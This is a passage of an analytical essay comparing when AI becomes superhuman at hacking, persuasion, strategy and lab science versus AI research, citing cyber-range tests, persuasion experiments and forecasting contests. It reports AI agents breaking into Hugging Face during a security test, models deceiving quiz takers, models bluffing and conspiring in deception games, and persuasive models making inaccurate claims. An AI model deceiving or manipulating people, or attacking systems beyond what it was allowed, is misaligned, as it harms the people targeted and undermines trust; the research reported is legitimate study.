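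AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps. One range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

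With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But finishing a 32-step attack at all requires planning and persistence as well as knowledge of software flaws, so the results are some evidence that planning and persistence carry over from coding. The ranges were easier than real targets. The model started with access to a small network, nobody tried to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

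### Did the hacking skill come from coding?

Anthropic thinks so, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks at all.

Outsiders can't check this, and a model could get a lot of relevant practice without any task labelled "security". Fixing bugs is ordinary coding work, and some bugs are security flaws. The pretraining text presumably also included a lot of writing by security researchers. But a developer could produce a good hacker in these ways while trying to produce a good programmer, so they do little to support the view that AI research skill will become superhuman before hacking skill.

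The size of the jump also fits Anthropic's account. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that Mythos's general capabilities were also at least six months ahead of schedule. If Anthropic had given security special attention, we might expect the security scores to have jumped much further than the general ones. The confidence interval is too wide to rule this out, but the simplest explanation is that hacking improved along with everything else.

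Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reported that its Astra model had advanced significantly in both cybersecurity and agentic coding, where a model works on software by itself over many steps. Neither company has published an experiment that would show whether coding practice itself makes a model better at hacking. That would require training two copies of a model, giving only one of them extra coding practice, and comparing how well they hack.

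### Has hacking already become superhuman?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) claimed that AI models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and were becoming competitive with the best. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evidence for a leap is stronger for exploitation. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into serious working exploits 1% of the time, while Mythos did so 72% of the time. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

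Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also compared the model to elite researchers, but said it hadn't found any new classes of flaw. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Some of that rise must come from spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and companies were searching much harder.

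Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But the maintainers had already searched curl with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

OpenAI's ratings are the closest thing to an official threshold. It first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company gave Astra the more serious rating of "Critical", the first model to get it. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

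- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and developed working exploits for both. OpenAI itself concluded from its whole investigation that Astra was Critical. The definition of Critical doesn't mention human performance, and human specialists also find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so a model could be Critical without being better than the best of them.

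Five days after that announcement, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an AI research intern. We can't directly compare hacking skill with research skill, but a system that breaks well-protected software without guidance seems closer to the best hackers than an intern is to the best researchers.

The answer therefore depends on the bar. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Bar | Hacking | AI research |
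|---|---|---|
| Median professional | Passed for finding and exploiting flaws | Passed for much of research engineering |
| Best specialist at part of the job | Close, perhaps passed | Passed for some optimisation problems |
| Best specialist at the whole job | Unclear: the ranges had no active defenders | Not passed: agents do badly on open-ended questions |
| Bostrom's superpower: better than the rest of civilisation combined | Not passed | Not passed |

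Exploiting a known flaw is only one part of hacking, so it is fairer to compare it with one part of AI research, such as speeding up a kernel, than with the whole. METR found that early models could beat nine human experts at a kernel problem well before Mythos Preview existed. By this comparison, AI research skill may have become superhuman first.

Hacking as a whole job looks closer to becoming superhuman than AI research does. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, while a researcher may need months to learn whether a direction was promising. Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview also suggests this. The model was competitive with the best humans at exploiting software but fell short of the company's own research scientists and engineers, and the system card (the document describing the model's tests) includes examples of these shortcomings.

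A defended organisation is harder to attack than a piece of software, because its staff can notice the intrusion and respond. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This proves that agents can break into real companies as well as simulated ones, but human criminals do so too, so it doesn't prove that the agents were superhuman. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time defence, and success against those would be much better evidence of superhuman skill.

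Hacking will probably become superhuman before AI research as a whole does. It probably already is superhuman, if that means finding and exploiting flaws faster and more cheaply than specialists can. AI research is therefore unlikely to be the first power-relevant capability to become superhuman, though it could still come before persuasion, strategy and the others. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that hacking would be among the first skills to matter geopolitically, partly because it needs no laboratory supplies.

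### Using a computer like an office worker

Hacking is probably the best example of a skill that comes with coding. Operating ordinary software with a screen, mouse and keyboard also looks closely related to coding, but AI systems were much worse at it than at coding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the computer-use tasks AI agents could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software and reasoning tasks they could.

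Much of this estimate comes from OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people succeeded at about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded at a little over 40%. A system therefore needs to score 73%, not 100%, to match people, and one that scores 40% is already more than halfway to human performance.

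OSWorld scores can also understate how well an agent understands a task. In the OSWorld paper, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. METR wasn't sure that this explained the whole gap, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it. The factor of 40 to 100 is very rough because METR had only an overall score for OSWorld and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

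These results are from the first half of 2025 and are now a poor guide to AI's skill at using computers, which was improving about as fast as coding. But they show that a good coding agent can lack a skill that most office workers have. Vision may be part of the reason, because an agent that can't reliably find the right button won't finish a form, even if its working habits are excellent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

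### Is there one ability behind many scores?

A general ability would matter most for skills that have little in common with coding, such as persuasion. Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

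*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, both on the same scale. The more a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its predicted score. The method chooses the numbers whose predictions best match the real scores. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single capability number per model predicts scores very well across 39 benchmarks. It would predict them badly if models had many separate talents.

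Epoch AI checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation. Coding, science and mathematics benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, as we would expect if they all drew on the same ability.

Epoch AI also found a smaller pattern that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at simulated office work, computer use and a factory-building game, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". It fits the idea that long autonomous tasks depend on the same working habits, and that a developer can improve those habits without improving everything else as much.

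The common factor may be partly an artifact of the data, though. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone produces high correlations. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Epoch AI warns that some of its benchmarks include models released as far apart as 2019 and 2025, which would rank in much the same order on almost any test. It also filled in missing scores from similar cases for its principal component analysis, which may have made models look more alike than they are.

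Developers' choices could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, because it would be less necessary if coding skill carried over to everything.

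*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of real capability. Wei's point about popular benchmarks implies that the distortion is probably worst for skills that are hard to score.

Mythos Preview's hacking skill is some evidence for the deep world, because Anthropic apparently didn't train for it specifically. But hacking and coding share so much knowledge that this overlap could explain the result without a general ability. A large gain in persuasion or negotiation from coding practice alone would be much stronger evidence. In the deep world, AI research can't get very far ahead of a skill that is already close to the human level, because each improvement in AI research also raises that skill. In the contingent world, developers could push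 AI research far ahead while improving only closely related skills, such as hacking.

### Why equal growth still gives an order

Skills can rise together and still become superhuman years apart. METR's 2025 comparison is the clearest illustration. Its researchers took nine existing benchmarks and estimated time horizons for the models that had public scores. They assumed that a model with a time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

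*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*))),

with an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. The slope β measures how much harder longer tasks are. Where METR had only a benchmark's overall score, it used 0.6, the average for its own software tasks. A model that completes 100-minute tasks half the time would then complete 200-minute tasks about 35% of the time.

For software, competition mathematics and science questions, METR found time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Computer use was growing at a similar rate from a much lower level, which put it about two years behind. The lag follows from the other two figures. If two skills both double every *d* months and one has a time horizon *r* times as long, the other will take

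*d* × log₂ *r* months

to reach the level that the leading skill has today. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so with a doubling time of four months the lag is 21 to 27 months. The leading skill will have moved on by then, and the lag will be the same as before. It shrinks only if growth speeds up or the slower skill starts to catch up.

Even when AI systems are equally good at two skills, they can become superhuman at one first because the best humans set a lower bar there. Suppose that matching the best hackers requires a time horizon of one working week, and matching the best AI researchers requires eight. Going from one week to eight takes three doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, hacking would become superhuman a year earlier. These numbers are invented, but the most valuable research projects plausibly take longer than most attacks.

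Growth rates also differ more than the main comparison suggests. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving software was doubling the distance or time between failures only about every 20 months. Over two years, a skill that doubles every four months improves 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months improves about 2.3-fold. METR used a different method for driving, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

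The other benchmarks may show similar growth rates partly because they have the same bias towards tasks that are easy to score, and their designers may also pick fields where progress is about to happen. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. None of METR's nine benchmarks measures persuasion, so its time horizon could be longer or shorter than that of AI research.

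## Could superhuman persuasion come first?

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. If he was right, AI might also become superhuman at persuasion before AI research, but it could instead become superhuman at AI research first, then persuasion, then general intelligence.

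"Persuasion" covers at least four abilities, and AI systems could acquire them years apart:

- changing someone's opinion in one conversation
- getting someone to do something costly
- keeping influence over someone for weeks
- manipulating an organisation that is on its guard

Researchers have tested the first thoroughly and the last hardly at all.

### Changing an opinion in one conversation

The early experiments compared AI with ordinary people. Francesco Salvi and others found in 2025 that a language model was more likely than a human opponent to increase agreement in an online debate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such experiments usually didn't pay people for persuading anyone, so they may not have tried very hard.

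In an experiment with 1,242 participants, some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chatted with each quiz taker and argued for one of two possible answers. That answer was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider when the answer was wrong, at 45.7% compared with 35.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over people. At least one model could therefore already beat motivated amateurs, but the experiment didn't include expert persuaders.

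Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effects below are differences from that group, in points on the 100-point scale.

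| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople, the best from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

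The two columns don't add up to the same total in every row because the last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment and the others come from a pooled analysis. The debaters included four world champions and could win up to £1,000. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. It is hard to think of a fairer human team for this task, although experienced negotiators or politicians might have done better.

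### Speed or skill?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true.

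So the AI probably had an advantage over the debaters because it delivered more arguments in the time available, not because it chose better ones. That still counts as superhuman in a live text chat, where nobody can type at that speed, though the chat software also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. But a lobbyist writing to a minister has days to put 37 claims into a memo, and in a meeting, both sides can speak only as fast as the listener can follow. AI might be no better than a human expert in those settings, though it would be much cheaper and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

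### Can developers train for persuasion?

Training can make models more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025; final version in *Science*) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

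They also used 56,283 conversations to train a grader that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For the leading commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for picking the best one to help much.

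More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Using the grader lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling models to use information lowered accuracy much more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when given that instruction and 78% otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

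That March 2025 version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training, which may not have aimed at persuasion. Persuasion could therefore improve as a side effect, as hacking did. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

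Deliberate training is harder, because measuring changes of opinion or donations is slow and noisy. For example, the debaters held about 1,000 conversations before their coaching and about 1,000 after. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, but the margin of error was 1.5, so nobody can tell whether the coaching worked. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so reducing it to half a point would take nine times as many, or about 9,000 before and 9,000 after.

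Companies have far more data on engagement, such as whether a user keeps replying or comes back the next day. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. But a model that holds people's attention doesn't necessarily change their minds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with the debaters, conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed-down AI and 6.5 with the full-speed AI, yet the slowed-down AI changed opinions by 4.2 points less. A developer that trained only on engagement would have missed almost all of that difference.

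A model can also practise without live human listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from records of people persuading one another, and found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive in those environments. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used games in which players talk to their teammates and try to deduce one another's hidden roles. The rules determine who wins, so a program can score every game. Training raised a small model's win rate against a much stronger one from 33% to 81% on three games, and from 39% to 54% on three it hadn't practised.

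These results weaken the claim that social skills can't have automatic feedback. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar games, which suggests that only part of the improvement carried over from the practice games. The opponents were AI models, so the gains may not apply to people. We would learn much more from training a model this way and then testing it on human listeners.

### Is there a ceiling?

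People may be hard to persuade, however good the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) note that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on persuasion. They estimated that a model with the best combination of the features they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. Ten times as much training compute would add only about 1.6 points.

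The contest with the debaters also suggests diminishing returns. Persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The full-speed AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed-down one and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would require tripling the number again, to about 114 claims per conversation. At the same number of words per claim, that is about 5,900 words, which would take 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most people would probably stop reading before the end. A model that found better arguments could avoid this limit, but the experiments provide little evidence that models do this.

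A ceiling on persuasion limits how much the skill is worth, but it doesn't prevent AI from being superhuman, because it limits human persuaders too. There may still be considerable room for improvement, since 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

### From opinions to actions

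People who change their minds don't necessarily do anything about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a neutral chat. These are large effects, but the experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI was more persuasive than a good campaigner.

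The fact-heavy approach that worked well on opinions was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across 15 combinations of model and approach, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, but these results don't justify assuming that the model best at changing opinions is also best at getting people to act.

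In their last experiment, a more direct test against professionals, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

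The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

However, people lose little by giving away part of an unexpected £1. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money. The canvassers were also working by text, while much of their experience was presumably in person. AI is probably superhuman at getting small donations in a text chat, but the evidence doesn't extend to large donations, votes or decisions that could damage someone's career.

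### Does the influence last?

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the contest with the debaters questioned 2,782 people again, usually about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could easily be zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months, although the uncertainty was large. The researchers had registered an analysis plan in advance for the original experiments, but not for this follow-up.

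If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but the AI's effect retained about 14%. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the change disappears quickly while a small part may last. AI still beats people on that measure, by 1.5 points.

A persuader who wants influence for weeks would normally keep talking to the target, and researchers know much less about persuasion over repeated conversations. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question, leaving about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' effectiveness stayed constant. Because Claude's lead shrank this much within a single session, the result suggests that an AI might not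 keep its advantage for weeks. But the model is now old, and it was told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A persuader that was usually right might gain trust instead of losing it.

Most lasting influence also comes from people we know, but the persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to. AI might become a trusted adviser to someone who uses it every day, but none of the experiments followed such a relationship and compared it with a human one.

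### People who are on their guard

The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study knew that their partner could be an AI and might mislead them, but this didn't fully protect them. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% for those whom humans tried to mislead and 55.1% for those whom Claude tried to mislead.

Quiz takers followed Claude's advice much less often after they caught it trying to deceive them. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a deception attempt that left them at least 80% confident of the right answer. With human persuaders, the rate hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%, so Claude's lead almost vanished once people had reason to distrust it. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but a wary official would probably start out more like the quiz takers who had already caught Claude deceiving them.

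Social deduction games test deception against people who expect it. A few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone has to decide whom to believe. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reported that the five best models on SUS-Bench, a Mafia-style game, scored above the best human players. SUS-Bench's makers say that more than 250,000 people have played it. They published the results themselves, on their own scale and without peer review, so the claim is promising but not established.

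Success at one game might also not carry over to other social settings. *MindGames* (2026), written by the organisers and participants of a NeurIPS competition, argues that tests based on a single game can't measure the sustained reasoning that real interactions require. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play one another in many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a similar game. The models bluffed creatively and coordinated their conspiracies well, but he also saw limits in their long-term strategy.

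Organisations have defences that these games lack. An official can ignore a message, ask for identification or phone a colleague to check a story. The AI had 14 minutes of attention from paid volunteers, and a stranger would struggle to get that much from a minister. Many decisions also need several people's consent. If five officials must all agree and each decides independently, an AI that converts each opponent 48% of the time would win over all five only about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a human persuader with a 34% success rate.

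Real officials talk to each other, so one whom the AI convinces can repeat its argument to colleagues who trust them, but one who becomes suspicious can warn everybody. The AI would have to choose whom to approach and in what order, which is largely a problem of strategy. No published experiment seems to have compared an AI with a skilled human at manipulating a guarded organisation.

### Did persuasion come first?

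Altman's prediction has held up well for changing opinions in live text conversations. AI became superhuman at this by around the end of 2025, while agents were still doing poor open-ended research in mid-2026. AI is probably also superhuman at obtaining small favours. Its ability to get people to make sacrifices or to keep someone's trust for weeks is largely untested, and its ability to manipulate a guarded organisation has not been tested at all.

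If a text conversation counts as persuasion, then AI therefore became superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at AI research, and the strong research-first claim is false. But a 14-minute chat is only part of what a skilled political operator does, and AI may have become superhuman at such chats after it became superhuman at one part of AI research, such as speeding up a kernel.

AI systems look somewhat more likely to become superhuman at the whole job of AI research before the whole job of persuasion, because developers put much more effort into research skill and can score more of the work easily. This judgement is weak because nobody knows how good today's models would be at manipulating an organisation. An ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment on a real ministry, so the first good evidence may come from someone who tries it without approval.

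## How far along are strategy, laboratory science and ordinary paid work?

The three remaining capabilities on Bostrom's list are strategy, technology research and economic productivity. Laboratory science, a large part of technology research, is the most likely of these to become superhuman after AI research. Strategy might too, but nobody can measure it well enough to say. For ordinary paid work, the answer depends on whether we compare single tasks or whole jobs.

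### Why strategy has no accepted test

Testing strategy directly would mean scoring whole campaigns, which take months or years. Each campaign happens only once, so nobody can see how a different plan would have turned out. Even afterwards, experts often disagree about which plan was best. A plan that beats one opponent may lose to another, so any score depends on the opponent.

Luck makes strategic skill even harder to measure. If a superb strategist wins 60% of evenly matched contests and an ordinary one wins 50%, it takes about 200 contests to tell them apart reliably. A program can play 200 games of chess in an afternoon, but nobody will let an AI run 200 election campaigns, so researchers test parts of strategy instead. Forecasting is the part they test best.

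### Forecasting tournaments

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on that benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

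These results suggest that AI is about as good as the best human forecasters, but not clearly better. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that if the company Cassi AI's entry were only as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still do at least this well by chance 41% of the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournament wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has little reason to play down the wins.

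Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters' results from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

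Early results can also reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one was above it in April. At that time, superforecasters also clearly led on questions from prediction markets, with a Brier score of about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome 80% would score 0.04, and one who always gave it 76% would score about 0.058.

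AI forecasters can practise on past events in a way that people can't. A developer can give an AI only the information available before an event, score its forecast, change its instructions, wipe its memory and try again. Forecasting is therefore a part of strategy that developers can check automatically, and AI's rapid progress at it fits Wei's law.

A strategist needs both ordinary forecasts and conditional ones, which predict what will happen if something else does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) draws this distinction. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts thought it was still worse at them than top superforecasters, although they were waiting for better measurements.

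Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Companies that cut their prices may often be in trouble, so a price cut could predict bankruptcy even if it makes bankruptcy less likely. A chief executive needs to know what the price cut would cause. She also has to think of the option herself, whereas forecasters in a tournament are given the questions.

### Business simulations and negotiation games

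Business simulations test whether an agent can make coherent decisions over a long period. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, and its score depends on how much money it makes. This catches agents that forget an order or abandon a sensible plan. But the simulated customers follow rules the designers wrote, and no rival can do anything the designers didn't anticipate. An agent could score well by working out those rules, without being good at business.

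A real business would be a better test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects cities are planning or funding. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the service's first issues. The model did a lot of competent work, but the plan is good only if sales representatives pay for the service, and finding that out could take a year.

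In the negotiation game Diplomacy, seven players with their own goals make private deals and then move their armies, often breaking those deals. In 2022, Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game in an online league. This is some evidence that AI can handle alliances and betrayal, but Cicero included a planning system built for Diplomacy, so we can learn little from it about general-purpose models. Diplomacy also has a fixed board, known moves and a clear winner, whereas a strategist in politics or business can bring in new players, change the rules or decide not to compete.

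Strategy therefore looks less advanced than AI research largely because it is hard to measure. If a new model were a better strategist than any living general or chief executive, none of these tests would prove it. A better reason to expect strategy to lag is that developers can't easily train a skill they can't score. But the same difficulty would also delay AI research as a whole, because directing research depends on the same kind of judgement.

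### Designing experiments and doing them

Laboratory science involves designing experiments, which is mostly thinking, and carrying them out, which takes hands and equipment. AI systems are much better at designing them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer. It also claims a record on a test in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system to infer how it works. These results show gains over earlier models, but not how the new model compares with the best scientists.

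A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to credit an AI with a discovery. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen research group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have helped, but if the group is right, the announcement is weak evidence that an AI can make such a discovery by itself. A more convincing test would be to record everything the model had seen, have it make a surprising prediction, and have an independent laboratory check the prediction.

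The best evidence on practical laboratory work is a randomised trial, published by Hong et al. in February 2026, that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is four people and five people if the groups were about equal in size. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly have been anything from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six. A trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate.

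The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one. It also tested whether AI helps beginners, which is different from whether AI surpasses expert biologists, because a system could design brilliant experiments that a beginner couldn't carry out.

Robots might eventually do the beginner's manual work. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI "being able to act in the physical world". In Anthropic's tests with a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Its demonstrations with real robots included solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. These demonstrations are impressive for a model without special training, but unscrewing a bottle cap is easy for a laboratory technician.

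### How physical experiments slow progress

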